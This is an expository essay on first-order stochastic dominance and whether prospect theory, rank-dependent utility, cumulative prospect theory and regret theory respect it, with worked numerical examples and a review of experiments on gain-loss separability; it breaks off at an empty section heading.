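# First-order stochastic dominance in decision rules that weight gains and losses, and what it means for AI agents

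## Prospects, gains and losses, and what dominance means

First-order stochastic dominance is a way to compare two risky options without deciding how much risk a person should take. One option dominates another when it is at least as likely to reach or exceed any given payoff, and more likely to do so for some payoff. Economists worked out the basic theory in the 1960s, and almost all decision theorists consider it a mistake to choose a dominated option. Expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice, multiplies the utility of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results. A person who follows it never picks a dominated option, as long as more money brings more utility.

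Other rules sort outcomes into gains and losses and weight the two differently. Psychologists and economists proposed them to describe how people actually choose. The best known is cumulative prospect theory, published in 1992. Computer scientists have since applied these rules to automated planning, for instance in *Risk-aware Markov Decision Processes Using Cumulative Prospect Theory* (2025). Only some of these rules respect dominance.

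### Prospects, reference points and value functions

A prospect, often called a lottery, is a list of possible outcomes with their probabilities. A coin flip that wins $100 on heads and loses $50 on tails is a prospect with two outcomes, +100 and −50, each with probability one half.

Writing the outcomes as +100 and −50 assumes a reference point, the outcome that counts as zero. Outcomes better than the reference point are gains, and worse ones are losses. Here the reference point is the money the person had before the flip. Someone who had been counting on an extra $100 might take that as zero instead, and then heads breaks even and tails is a loss of $150. A mixed prospect has at least one gain and at least one loss, so the coin flip is mixed for the first person but not for the second, even though the payoffs are the same.

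A value function u assigns each outcome a score. It is strictly increasing, so a better outcome always scores higher, and it equals zero at the reference point. A common choice, with the 1992 parameters, is u(x) = x^0.88 for gains and u(x) = −2.25 × (−x)^0.88 for losses, which makes a loss count 2.25 times as much as a gain of the same size. A gain of $100 then scores 57.5 and a loss of $50 scores −70.4, so the coin flip averages −6.4. A person who scored outcomes this way and weighted them by their actual probabilities would turn it down, even though it pays $25 on average.

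### When one prospect dominates another

Prospect P dominates prospect Q if, for every payoff level, P is at least as likely as Q to reach that level, and for at least one level P is more likely. Three mixed prospects illustrate the comparison.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win $100 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Nothing | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Lose $50 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Chance of +$100 or better | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
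| Chance of $0 or better | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Chance of −$50 or better | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A dominates B because it offers a better chance of winning and a better chance of avoiding a loss. Neither A nor C dominates the other, because C offers a better chance of winning the $100, A offers a better chance of avoiding a loss, and dominance provides no way to trade one off against the other. Dominance is therefore a very modest standard. Tarsney (2018) points out in *Exceeding Expectations* that, on its own, it does not even require choosing to save 1,000 lives with probability 0.5 over saving 10 lives with probability 0.51.

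The same relation turns up in the literature in several forms. Many papers use the cumulative distribution F(x), the probability of getting x or less. P dominates Q when P's cumulative distribution is nowhere higher than Q's and somewhere lower, because P then has less probability piled up at the bottom. The chance of ending with $0 or less, for instance, is 0.5 under A and 0.6 under B. (The direction can trip up a reader. Manski and Tetenov (2023), in *Statistical Decision Theory Respecting Stochastic Dominance*, measure outcomes as losses, so their dominating distribution is the one to avoid.)

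Another form concerns agreement. P dominates Q exactly when every increasing utility function gives P the higher expected score. Manski and Tetenov credit this result to Quirk and Saposnik in 1962 and to two pairs of economists in 1969. For a prospect with outcomes x₁ < x₂ < … < xₙ, the expected score is

E[u] = u(x₁) + the sum, for i from 2 to n, of [u(xᵢ) − u(xᵢ₋₁)] × Pr(xᵢ or better).

The total is the score of the worst outcome plus each increase in score from one outcome to the next, multiplied by the chance of getting at least the higher outcome. If u is increasing, each of these increases is positive, so a prospect with a better chance of reaching every level above the worst must have the higher total. For the converse, suppose Q is more likely than P to reach some level. Q then has the higher total under a function that equals 0 below that level and 1 from there up, and still does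 if the function is tilted slightly upward to make it strictly increasing. *A Course in Dynamic Optimization* (2024) uses the same kind of step function in its proof.

By the same formula, A's lead over B is 0.1 × [u(100) − u(−50)], which is positive for any increasing u. The ranking of A and C depends on u, because A's lead over C is 0.1 × {[u(0) − u(−50)] − [u(100) − u(0)]}. This is positive only if moving from the loss to zero adds more value than moving from zero to the win. C ranks higher if value equals money, but A ranks higher under the 1992 value function, by 7.7 to 6.4.

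The last form is the one that the philosophical argument needs. If P dominates Q, it is always possible to pair up their outcomes so that P is at least as good in every state of the world and better in some. Picture a drum with ten numbered tickets and one draw:

- A loses $50 on tickets 1 to 3, pays nothing on 4 and 5, and wins $100 on 6 to 10.
- B loses $50 on tickets 1 to 4, pays nothing on 5 and 6, and wins $100 on 7 to 10.

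A does better on tickets 4 and 6 and equally well on the other eight. The general method ranks each prospect's outcomes from worst to best and compares them at each percentile. Levy and Wiener (1998), in *Stochastic Dominance and Prospect Dominance with Subjective Weighting Functions*, give the corresponding condition that the dominating prospect's outcome is at least as good at every percentile.

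A prospect can first-order stochastically dominate another without being better in every state, which is a stronger relation called statewise dominance. Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, give an example with a coin flip. One gamble pays $4 on heads and $2 on tails, and the other pays $1 on heads and $3 on tails. The first dominates because heads and tails are equally likely, and its higher and lower payoffs ($4 and $2) beat the other's ($3 and $1). But if the coin lands tails, the first gamble pays $1 less than the second.

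### A higher mean, and second-order dominance

A dominating prospect always has the higher average payoff, because it has higher expected utility under every increasing utility function, including u(x) = x. A higher average is not enough for dominance, though. For example, C averages $40 and A averages $35, yet C does not dominate A.

Second-order dominance is a weaker relation that takes attitude to risk into account. P second-order dominates Q when everyone whose utility function is increasing and concave (each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before) ranks P at least as high as Q. First-order dominance implies second-order dominance, but not the reverse. For example, a sure loss of $50 has the same average as an even chance of losing $100 or nothing, but it carries no risk, so it dominates in the second-order sense. First-order dominance does not rank the two, because the gamble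 is more likely to end at $0 or better and the sure loss is more likely to end at −$50 or better.

Rules that weight gains and losses are often designed to violate second-order dominance. The 1992 value function is convex for losses, and it assigns −70.4 to the sure loss and −64.7 to the gamble. Levy and Wiener define a separate order, prospect stochastic dominance, for S-shaped functions like this one, which are concave for gains and convex for losses. This order also ranks the gamble above the sure loss. People can reasonably disagree about whether a rule should favor risk when losses are at stake, but that dispute doesn't affect first-order dominance, which both cautious and reckless choosers can respect. From here on, "dominance" means first-order dominance.

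### Weak and strict respect

A rule respects dominance weakly if it never ranks the dominated prospect above the dominating one, and strictly if it always ranks the dominating one higher. Only weak respect allows the rule to rank the two equally.

A rule that compares prospects only by their worst outcomes never ranks a dominated prospect higher, because the dominating prospect's worst outcome is at least as good. But A and B both have a worst outcome of −$50, so they tie under this rule, and an agent that breaks ties at random will choose B, the dominated prospect, half the time. Comparing prospects by a single percentile has the same defect, since A and B both give a $50 loss at the 20th percentile. Manski and Tetenov count percentiles among the measures that respect dominance, which is true in the weak sense that a dominated prospect never ranks higher. Tarsney's principle, that an option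 is permissible only if no other option dominates it, requires the strict sense, in which a dominated prospect always ranks lower.

Expected utility respects dominance strictly when the utility function is strictly increasing. Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024), in *Share the Sugar*, note that the same holds for several rivals of expected utility, including rank-dependent theories, which let an outcome's weight depend on its rank from worst to best. *Risk-aware Markov Decision Processes Using Cumulative Prospect Theory* uses "increasing" more loosely, for probability weighting functions (which replace probabilities with decision weights) that never fall but may be flat in places. If such a function is flat between 0.4 and 0.5, a 50% chance of $100 and a 40% chance of $100 get the same weight and the same score, although the first dominates the second.

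### Why respect dominance at all

The usual argument has two premises and uses the pairing result to join them. Russell, in *Fixing Stochastic Dominance*, lays it out most carefully.

One premise, statewise dominance, is that prospect A is at least as good as prospect B if A is certain to turn out at least as well. We judge a prospect by weighing the ways it might turn out. If A turns out at least as well as B in every state, then every point in B's favour is matched by one at least as strong in A's favour, so no way of weighing the points can put B ahead. The strict version adds that A is better than B if A also has a positive probability of turning out better.

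The other premise, which Russell calls Stochasticism, is that two prospects are equally good if they give the same outcomes with the same probabilities, whichever events bring those outcomes about.

If A and B instead pay out on separate drums, A may lose $50 while B wins $100 (this happens 12% of the time if the draws are independent), so statewise dominance does not apply. But there are prospects A′ and B′ that have the same payoff probabilities as A and B and pay out on one shared drum, arranged as above, so that A′ statewise dominates B′. Stochasticism implies that A is as good as A′ and B is as good as B′. So A is better than B, provided that these comparisons are transitive.

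Tarsney adds a less formal argument. If someone defends taking the dominated option by citing any feature that makes it worth choosing to a certain degree, the dominating option is at least as likely to be worth choosing to that degree. He knows of no widely discussed normative decision theory that violates the principle.

Hardly anyone attacks the premise about statewise dominance. The pressure falls on Stochasticism.

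### Regret

Regret theory assumes that people compare what they got with what they would have got from the option they turned down. That comparison depends on which outcomes occur together, information that Stochasticism ignores. Bardakhchyan and Allahverdyan (2023), in *Regret theory, Allais' Paradox, and Savage's omelet*, study a general version of the rule. It compares X with Y by taking the difference in utility (Y's outcome minus X's) for each joint result, applying an increasing function g that treats gains and shortfalls symmetrically, and averaging the results. If the average is positive, the rule favours Y. They also assume that g is super-additive, so one large difference weighs at least as much as the same difference split in two.

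A small example, with utility equal to money, shows the conflict. There are three equally likely states.

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | $1 | $11 | $21 |
| Y | $20 | $0 | $10 |

X dominates Y because its outcomes are those of Y with a dollar added to each, assigned to the states in a different order. Let g square each difference and keep its sign. Y is $19 better in state 1, which contributes 19² = 361 in favour of Y. X is $11 better in each of the other two states, which contribute 11² = 121 each in favour of X. The total is 119 in favour of Y, so the rule selects the dominated prospect because of the one large regret in state 1.

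If X and Y instead pay out on independent draws, there are nine equally likely combinations, and the same sum comes to 163 in favour of X. Bardakhchyan and Allahverdyan prove that regret agrees with dominance (in the weak sense) whenever the prospects are independent. For prospects that depend on the same events, they need a further condition. Roughly, relative to independent draws, high outcomes of X must coincide with low outcomes of Y at least as often as low outcomes of X coincide with high outcomes of Y. The prospects in the table violate this condition. Quiggin in 1990 and Levy in 2017 had already found that regret and dominance can conflict.

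One reply, which Tarsney makes about states in general, is to count the difference as part of the outcome. If missing out on $20 really hurts, then "$1, having passed up $20" is a worse outcome than "$1", and X no longer dominates Y once the outcomes are described in full. This saves the principle, but it makes an outcome's value depend on what else was on offer, and a defender who may redescribe outcomes that freely can explain away any violation.

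A better reply is that regret can also lead to cyclic preferences. If we take the extra dollar off X, so that it pays 0, 10 and 20 in the three states, and add a prospect Z that pays 10, 20 and 0, all three prospects offer the same payoffs with the same probabilities. They differ only in which state yields which payoff. With the same g, the rule favours Y over X, X over Z, and Z over Y. Anyone who finds such cycles irrational has a reason, independent of Stochasticism, to distrust these verdicts.

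### Cases where the state seems to matter

Caring about the state in which a payoff arrives does not always lead to circular preferences. Most people would value $50,000 more if their house had just burned down than if it were still standing, and a gambler might simply like winning on heads. Tarsney's reply works well in these cases, without the drawback it had for regret, because "$50,000 and no house" is a different outcome from "$50,000 and a house", whatever the alternatives were. Once the list of outcomes includes everything the chooser cares about, the state makes no further difference. But whoever writes the list has to include all of it. A rule that takes only dollar amounts as inputs cannot make this correction, and it may respect dominance over dollars while choosing badly by the person's own values.

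The hardest cases involve outcomes that a person cannot rank. Francis and Gustafsson describe someone torn between becoming a lawyer and becoming a poet, for whom an extra dollar of salary would not decide the matter. One gamble makes this person a lawyer on heads and a poet on tails. The second makes them a poet with an extra $1 on heads and a lawyer with an extra $1 on tails. Dominance requires preferring the second gamble, but however the coin lands, the person does not prefer its result to the first gamble's. Some philosophers conclude that it is permissible to have no preference between the gambles, and reject Stochasticism for such cases.

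Francis and Gustafsson answer that the person should look at the considerations behind the outcomes. Considerations of fulfilment support both gambles equally overall, the extra dollars support one of them, and nothing else supports the other. *Stochastic dominance and opaque sweetening* (2017) also defends dominance in such cases.

Russell thinks the usual definition goes wrong here for a separate reason. In his example, one café offers both good coffee and a quiet room two times in three, and is otherwise closed. Another offers both, only the coffee, or only the quiet, each one time in three. The customer cannot rank coffee alone against quiet alone. For every outcome, the first café is at least as likely as the second to provide something at least as good, so it dominates by the usual definition. But one time in three, the first café provides neither, while the second always provides at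 least one. If getting neither is bad enough, the second café is the better choice. Russell's definition instead compares the chances of getting any outcome in a set, such as "coffee or quiet or both". It coincides with the usual definition when outcomes can be placed on the real number line.

A value function places every outcome in a single ranking. Rules that use one to score gains and losses therefore never face outcomes that can't be compared, such as careers in law and poetry, so the argument for dominance is well founded for these rules.

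### The question for gain-loss rules

A decision rule can weight probabilities and still respect dominance. Levy and Wiener observe that if one cumulative distribution is nowhere higher than another, applying the same non-decreasing function to both preserves that order. They also recall that Kahneman and Tversky's original 1979 prospect theory, which weighted each probability on its own, could violate dominance. A rule that treats gains and losses differently needs a closer look, because a single improvement can change both sides of a mixed prospect. Going from B to A, for example, raises the chance of winning $100 from 0.4 to 0.5 and cuts the chance of losing $50 from 0.4 to 0.3. A rule that respects dominance strictly must raise its score for every such shift, whatever its size or starting point, and one that respects dominance weakly must never lower it. Which ways of weighting gains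 and losses, separately or jointly, guarantee this?

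## Rules that weight gains and losses separately

Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 prospect theory gives each outcome a weight that depends only on that outcome's own probability. If w is the probability weighting function, a prospect that pays xᵢ with probability pᵢ scores

V = w(p₁)u(x₁) + w(p₂)u(x₂) + … + w(pₙ)u(xₙ).

Expected utility is the special case w(p) = p. People depart from it in a regular way: many prefer a small chance of a large prize to a sure payment of the same average value. A function w that lies above p for small probabilities, and below p for moderate and large ones, can capture this. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, fitted the formula

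w(p) = p^γ / [p^γ + (1 − p)^γ]^(1/γ)

to the choices of 25 graduate students. The median γ was 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. The examples below use this function, and value equals money unless stated otherwise.

### Splitting a prize raises the score

Suppose a prospect pays one of the ten amounts $91, $92, and so on up to $100, each with probability 0.1. At γ = 0.61, w(0.1) is about 0.186. The ten amounts add up to $955, so the 1979 formula scores the prospect at about 178. A sure $100 has weight w(1) = 1 and scores 100. The formula therefore ranks the prospect far above the sure $100, even though the prospect never pays more than $100 and pays less nine times in ten.

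The ten weights add up to 1.86 instead of 1. Small probabilities get weights larger than the probabilities themselves, so splitting one large probability into many small ones increases the total weight. With losses, the extra weight lowers the score. A gamble with ten equally likely losses of $91 to $100 scores about −178, while a sure $100 loss scores −100, even though the gamble dominates the sure loss.

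Large probabilities produce the opposite error. Because w(0.5) is only 0.42, an even chance of $101 or $102 scores about 85 and ranks below a sure $100.

Any other curved w would also violate dominance. Suppose that w(p) + w(q) is greater than w(p + q) for some p and q. If a prospect that pays $100 with probability p + q is changed to pay a fraction of a cent less with probability q, and still $100 with probability p, it becomes worse, but its score goes up as long as the reduction is small enough. If w(p) + w(q) is less than w(p + q), paying a fraction of a cent more with probability q makes the score go down. Only a function with w(p) + w(q) = w(p + q) for all p and q avoids both problems, and the only such function that runs from 0 to 1 is w(p) = p. So the 1979 formula, applied to prospects of every kind, respects dominance only when it doesn't distort probabilities. Chateauneuf and Wakker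 (1999), in *An Axiomatization of Cumulative Prospect Theory for Decision Under Risk*, trace the discovery of the violation to a 1978 article by Peter Fishburn and to the 1979 paper itself.

### Restrictions and editing

Kahneman and Tversky confined their theory to prospects with at most two nonzero outcomes, which excludes ten-outcome prospects. For prospects that are certain to pay one of two gains, they used a special rule that counts the smaller gain in full and weights only the chance of the extra amount. The even chance of $101 or $102 then scores 101 + 0.42 × 1 = 101.42, which is above 100, as it should be.

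These restrictions remove many violations but not all of them. Consider two prospects that fall within the limits:

- The split prospect pays $100 with probability 0.1, $99 with probability 0.1, and otherwise nothing.
- The plain prospect pays $100 with probability 0.2, and otherwise nothing.

The plain prospect dominates, but it scores 26.1 and the split prospect scores 37.1.

Rescaling the weights to add up to one, which Tversky and Kahneman mention as a way to handle prospects with many outcomes, doesn't fully solve the problem either. It would correct the ten-outcome example, where each weight becomes 0.1. But the split prospect would still score higher, 37.8 to 30.0, because two 10% chances get more weight relative to the 80% chance of nothing than a single 20% chance does.

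Kahneman and Tversky dealt with the remaining cases by adding an editing stage before the scoring, in which the chooser discards any option that another plainly dominates. Someone offered both the split and the plain prospects would discard the split one without scoring it.

This repair can make preferences cyclic. Add a third option, a sure $32. Nothing dominates anything when the sure $32 is one of a pair, so the scores decide those comparisons:

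- The split prospect beats the sure $32, by 37.1 to 32.
- The sure $32 beats the plain prospect, by 32 to 26.1.
- The plain prospect beats the split prospect, because editing removes the split one.

When all three prospects are on offer, the chooser discards the split prospect and takes the sure $32. Without the plain prospect, which the chooser would not have taken anyway, editing no longer removes the split prospect, and the chooser takes it over the $32. This reversal happens because editing deletes a prospect only when one that dominates it is available, and leaves its inflated score in place for every other comparison. A stricter rule that discarded any prospect dominated by some conceivable prospect would discard every prospect, since adding a dollar to every payoff always produces a dominating one.

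Editing also relies on the chooser noticing that one option dominates the other. This is easy with two short lists of payoffs, but with long lists the chooser has to calculate the chance of reaching each payoff level under both options and compare them. Someone who has already calculated those chances may as well base the weights on them.

### Weighting the chance of doing at least this well

John Quiggin proposed this in 1981 and 1982, in what economists now call rank-dependent utility. His rule applies w to the probability of getting an outcome or anything better. The weight of a single outcome is the difference between two such values:

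weight of xᵢ = w(Pr(xᵢ or better)) − w(Pr(better than xᵢ)).

For the split prospect, the $100 prize has weight w(0.1) = 0.186, as before. The $99 prize now has weight w(0.2) − w(0.1) = 0.074, because it raises the chance of winning something from 0.1 to 0.2. The two weights add up to w(0.2), the weight of a single 20% chance, so splitting creates no extra weight.

| Prospect | 1979 weights | Rescaled to add to one | Rank-dependent weights |
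|---|---|---|---|
| Split ($100 or $99, 10% each) | 37.1 | 37.8 | 26.00 |
| Plain ($100, 20%) | 26.1 | 30.0 | 26.08 |
| Sure $32 | 32 | 32 | 32 |

The scores of 26.00 and 26.08 differ only slightly, as they should for prospects that differ by one dollar, one time in ten. The cycle also disappears, because all three comparisons now depend on a single score. The ten-outcome prospect scores 94.9, between its lowest and highest payoffs.

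Tversky and Kahneman adopted Quiggin's idea in 1992 and applied it twice, once to gains and once to losses. Their rule is cumulative prospect theory (CPT). A gain gets its weight from w+, applied to the chance of doing at least this well. A loss gets its weight from w−, applied to the chance of doing at least this badly, so that the weight of a loss xᵢ is

w−(Pr(xᵢ or worse)) − w−(Pr(worse than xᵢ)).

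Both functions start at the extremes and work towards the reference point. The score of a prospect is the gain part plus the loss part, a property called gain-loss separability. For a random payoff X of any kind, including one with a continuous range of outcomes, the rule is

CPT(X) = ∫₀^∞ w+(Pr(u(X) > t)) dt − ∫₀^∞ w−(Pr(u(X) < −t)) dt.

The first integral adds up the weighted chances of exceeding each level of value above the reference point. The second adds up the weighted chances of falling short of each level below it.

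Prospects A and B from the previous section, which can win $100, lose $50 or pay nothing, show how the two parts work. With the 1992 value function, a $100 gain is worth 57.5 and a $50 loss −70.4. B wins with probability 0.4 and loses with probability 0.4, which gives weights of 0.370 for the gain and 0.392 for the loss. A wins with probability 0.5 and loses with probability 0.3, which gives weights of 0.421 and 0.328. The score rises from about −6.3 for B to about 1.2 for A. Neither pair of weights adds up to one, but this doesn't affect the score, because the missing weight would fall on the outcome zero, whose value is zero.

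Quiggin's rule is the special case of CPT in which w−(p) = 1 − w+(1 − p). This implies that w+(0.5) is below one half exactly when w−(0.5) is above one half. Tversky and Kahneman tested this with 25 students, and none fitted the pattern, since both values were below one half for every student. Quiggin's rule already satisfies dominance with a single function, so the case for two separate functions rests on evidence about how people choose.

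People sometimes choose dominated options when the dominance is hard to see. The 1979 theory could allow for this, because editing removed dominated options only when the dominance was obvious. Tversky and Kahneman acknowledge that the 1992 version can no longer explain such choices, because it respects dominance.

### Why increasing functions are enough

The proof extends the one for expected utility. List every outcome of P and Q, together with zero, in increasing order: z₁ < z₂ < … < zₘ. Rearranging the decision weights gives each prospect's CPT score as a gain sum minus a loss sum:

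- The gain sum adds up [u(zᵢ) − u(zᵢ₋₁)] × w+(Pr(zᵢ or better)) over every zᵢ above zero.
- The loss sum adds up [u(zᵢ₊₁) − u(zᵢ)] × w−(Pr(zᵢ or worse)) over every zᵢ below zero.

All the differences in u are positive because u is increasing. If P dominates Q, then P is at least as likely as Q to yield zᵢ or better for each i, so each term in P's gain sum is at least as large as the matching term in Q's. P is also no more likely than Q to yield zᵢ or worse, so each term in P's loss sum is at most as large as the matching term in Q's. P's score is therefore at least as high as Q's.

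To show strict respect, suppose P is more likely than Q to reach zₖ or better. If zₖ is a gain and w+ is strictly increasing, the term for zₖ is strictly larger in P's gain sum than in Q's. If zₖ is zero or a loss, the next outcome down, zₖ₋₁, is a loss, and P is less likely than Q to end there or worse. If w− is strictly increasing, the term for zₖ₋₁ is therefore strictly smaller in P's loss sum than in Q's. In both cases, P scores strictly higher.

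The condition on the weighting functions is also necessary. If w+ gave more weight to a probability of 0.3 than to 0.4, a 30% chance of winning $100 would score higher than a 40% chance. Likewise, if w− did this, a 40% chance of losing $100 would score higher than a 30% chance. So CPT respects dominance weakly if and only if neither weighting function ever decreases. For prospects with finitely many outcomes, it respects dominance strictly if and only if both functions are strictly increasing.

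The argument doesn't depend on how much a loss counts relative to a gain or on the curvature of the value function, and the weighting functions don't have to be continuous. Wang and Wu (2025), in *Prudence and higher-order risk attitudes in the rank-dependent utility model*, allow functions with jumps and flat stretches, and note that rank-dependent utility still respects dominance in the weak sense. An extreme example is the rule from the previous section that leaves A and B tied. Its w is 0 everywhere below 1 and jumps to 1 at certainty, so it scores each prospect by its worst outcome.

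The proof assumes that both prospects are scored from the same reference point. Suppose someone counts a sure $10 as a gain of $10, but had hoped for $30 from another source and so counts a sure $20 from it as a loss of $10. They will rank the $10 above the $20, whatever the weighting functions are.

Chateauneuf and Wakker also show that dominance is one of the assumptions from which CPT can be derived. A person's preferences fit CPT with a continuous value function exactly when they form a complete and transitive ranking, are continuous, respect dominance and meet a condition called tradeoff consistency. An example adapted from theirs explains the last condition. Suppose someone prefers

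- a one-in-three chance of $90, and otherwise $1, to a one-in-three chance of $95, and otherwise nothing; but
- a one-in-three chance of $95, and otherwise $8, to a one-in-three chance of $90, and otherwise $9.

Moving from $0 to $1 made up for having $90 instead of $95 as the top prize, but moving from $8 to $9 did not. This person therefore values the first dollar more than the ninth. Tradeoff consistency requires that no other pair of choices, measured the same way, shows the reverse. The comparison must stay within gains or within losses, because the weights can change when an outcome crosses zero.

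### Where the 1992 weighting function falls

Tversky and Kahneman's theory requires w+ and w− to be strictly increasing, but their formula for w is not always increasing. Rieger and Wang (2006), in *Cumulative prospect theory and the St. Petersburg paradox*, found by numerical calculation that w decreases over some range of probabilities when γ is 0.278 or less. Ingersoll (2008), in *Non-Monotonicity of the Tversky-Kahneman Probability-Weighting Function*, concluded that CPT could then lead to choices that violate first-order dominance.

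A low γ has a dramatic effect:

| Chance of winning $100 | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 85% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight at γ = 0.61 | 0.014 | 0.055 | 0.186 | 0.421 | 0.654 |
| Weight at γ = 0.2 | 0.082 | 0.075 | 0.058 | 0.054 | 0.079 |

At γ = 0.2, the rule scores a 1% chance of $100 above a 50% chance of $100, and a 0.1% chance above an 85% chance. The cumulative method doesn't change these comparisons, because each prospect has only one prize. With two prizes, some decision weights turn negative. For example, a 1% chance of $100 scores 7.5. Adding a 49% chance of $50 in cases that previously paid nothing lowers the score to about 6.5, because the $50 prize gets weight w(0.5) − w(0.01) = −0.021.

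The slope of w shows where the safe range lies. For γ between 0 and 1, w rises at p when

[γ + (1 − γ)p] × (1 − p)^(γ−1) is greater than (1 − γ) × p^γ.

For any p strictly between 0 and 1, the left side is greater than γ and the right side is less than 1 − γ, so w rises everywhere if γ is at least 0.5. Rieger and Wang prove this with these bounds on the slope. At γ = 0.25 and p = 0.1, the left side is 0.35 and the right side is 0.42, so w is falling there. A smaller γ widens the gap. For γ between 0.278 and 0.5, the evidence that w rises everywhere is numerical.

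How much this matters in practice depends on the estimates of γ. In most of the studies that Rieger and Wang list, γ is between 0.55 and 0.71. The exception is a study by Kilka and Weber, with values from 0.30 to 0.51. The problem occurs below 0.28, so the lowest of these values is close to it. Rieger and Wang conclude that the problem is not too severe, which is fair for typical estimates from groups of people. But the 0.61 is itself a median over 25 students, and a program that fits γ to one person's choices, searching the whole range from 0 to 1, can return a value below 0.28 unless the programmer sets a lower limit.

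Another solution is to change the formula. Drazen Prelec's function, w(p) = exp(−(−ln p)^γ), rises for every γ between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.2 it gives a 1% chance a weight of 0.26 and a 50% chance a weight of 0.39. These weights severely distort the true probabilities but keep them in the right order. Rieger and Wang suggest that experimenters should prefer such alternatives.

### Ties between infinite scores

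Rieger and Wang's main result is that a prospect with a finite average payoff can have an infinite CPT score, even when w is increasing. Pavlo Blavatskyy found this independently for prospects with discrete outcomes. With a value function u(x) = x^α for gains, this can happen when α is greater than γ, as it is with the 1992 values of α = 0.88 and γ = 0.61.

For example, if the chance of winning more than $x is x^(−1.2) for every x from 1 upwards, the average payoff is $6. But for tiny probabilities w(p) is close to p^0.61, which shrinks much more slowly than p, so the overweighted chances of enormous prizes make the score infinite. Adding a dollar to every payoff creates a prospect that dominates the original, but its score is also infinite. CPT therefore ranks the two equally and respects dominance only in the weak sense. Capping the possible payoffs or using a bounded value function removes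 the problem.

### Dominance does not require risk aversion

Dominance requires only that the weighting functions be increasing, while their curvature governs attitudes to risk. Consider two simple versions of Quiggin's rule, one with w(p) = p² and the other with w(p) = √p. An even chance of $100 scores 25 under the first, which is risk-averse, and about 71 under the second, which is risk-seeking. Both rules respect dominance because both functions are increasing. If the chance improves to 60%, the scores rise to 36 and about 77.

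Strong risk aversion is a dislike of any change that spreads payoffs further apart without altering their average. Wang and Wu recount that in Quiggin's rule, with smooth functions, it requires a concave utility function and a convex weighting function (one that gets steeper as p grows). They also examine third-order dominance, an even weaker relation that economists associate with precautionary saving. Apart from the worst-outcome rule, the only rules that respect third-order dominance score a prospect by its expected utility, or by a fixed mixture of its expected utility and the utility of its worst outcome. These rules also need stricter conditions on the utility function.

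CPT with the 1992 parameters respects dominance but is not strongly risk-averse. According to *Risk Aversion in Cumulative Prospect Theory*, strong risk aversion requires a convex weighting function for gains and a concave one for losses. The 1992 functions meet neither condition because both are concave near 0 and convex near 1. Tversky and Kahneman's students were not consistently risk-averse either. Their median values for a 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95% chance of $100 were $14, $25, $36, $52 and $78. The first value is nearly three times the gamble's average payoff, while the last is well below its average payoff of $95. The values rise at every step, which is all that dominance requires here.

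## Rules that weight gains and losses jointly

CPT has the property of gain-loss separability. If P+ is the gain part of a prospect P, with zero in place of every loss, and P− is its loss part, with zero in place of every gain, then

V(P) = V(P+) + V(P−).

Experimenters can test this without knowing anyone's value function or weighting functions. If it holds, someone who prefers L's gain part to H's and L's loss part to H's must also prefer L to H, but many people choose H.

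### Choices that reverse

Wu and Markle (2008), in *An Empirical Test of Gain-Loss Separability in Prospect Theory*, asked people to choose between mixed prospects, and also between their gain parts and between their loss parts. In one test, 81 participants made these choices:

| | H | L | Share choosing H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | 50%: win $4,200; 50%: lose $3,000 | 75%: win $3,000; 25%: lose $4,500 | 52% |
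| Gain parts | 50%: win $4,200 | 75%: win $3,000 | 15% |
| Loss parts | 50%: lose $3,000 | 25%: lose $4,500 | 37% |

Most participants preferred both parts of L, yet a narrow majority chose H. Neither prospect dominates the other, since H has the better top prize and L has the better chance of winning something. Choosing H therefore does not violate dominance, although L pays $525 more on average.

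(Sources differ on the size of L's loss. Greco and Rindone (2013), in *The bipolar Choquet integral representation*, give $4,500 in their text but $6,000 in their table of Wu and Markle's results. The smaller figure is probably right, because Wu and Markle use it themselves in a passage quoted in HKUST's *when gamblers make wrong call* (2010), a summary from the Hong Kong university where Markle worked.)

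Greco and Rindone's table covers 34 such tests. In nine of them, a majority chose H over L, but majorities preferred each part of L to the corresponding part of H. The opposite reversal never occurred. In 29 of the 34, a larger share of people chose H in the mixed choice than chose H's part in either of the part choices. HKUST reports the reversal in 28 tests, which can't be a count of majority reversals.

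Majorities can mislead because they may consist of different people. Anyone who values the parts separately and prefers H overall must prefer at least one of H's parts. In the test above, at most 15% + 37% = 52% of participants did, and 52% chose H. These percentages are compatible with everyone obeying separability only if nobody preferred both of H's parts and everyone who preferred one of them chose H, which is hard to believe. The same check doesn't rule out separability in any of the other 33 tests either. The percentages are also noisy. Two of the tests used identical loss parts, and the share choosing H's was 55% in one and 43% in the other. The best evidence against separability in these data is that the shift almost always favours H.

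### Marbles in a container

Birnbaum and Bahra (2007), in *Gain-Loss Separability and Coalescing in Risky Decision Making*, found a larger reversal. They described each prospect as a container of 100 colored marbles, with the color of one randomly drawn marble deciding the payoff. Their prospects F and G both average zero:

- F has 25 marbles that win $100, 25 that pay nothing and 50 that lose $50.
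- G has 50 marbles that win $50, 25 that pay nothing and 25 that lose $100.

In the mixed choice, 76% preferred F, but only 29% preferred its gain part and 35% its loss part. At most 64% therefore preferred at least one part, so at least 12% of participants chose F while preferring neither part, which doesn't fit separability. Some of them may have made errors, so Birnbaum and Bahra analysed individual answers with a model that allows each choice its own error rate, and the violations remained.

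The three choices also differed in how they grouped the marbles. The mixed choice listed F's 50 losing marbles as one group, while the choice between loss parts listed them as two groups of 25. The choice between gain parts split G's 50 winning marbles in the same way. If people respond to the number of groups, some of the reversal is due to the grouping rather than to mixing gains and losses.

Under CPT, it shouldn't matter whether marbles with the same payoff are shown as one group or several, an assumption called coalescing. Birnbaum and Bahra also tested this assumption and found that people violated it. Greco and Rindone doubt that the marble format is a fair test, because someone who sees 25 white marbles and then another 50 white marbles, all paying nothing, may wonder how the two groups differ. That doubt would also apply to the test of separability, which used the same format.

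Por and Budescu (2012), in *Revisiting the Gain-Loss Separability Assumption in Prospect Theory*, re-examined whether separability holds, noting that earlier studies had used different methods to elicit preferences. They also pointed out that if it fails, results from prospects with only gains or only losses may not carry over to mixed ones. Most of the evidence for CPT comes from these unmixed prospects.

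### Three explanations

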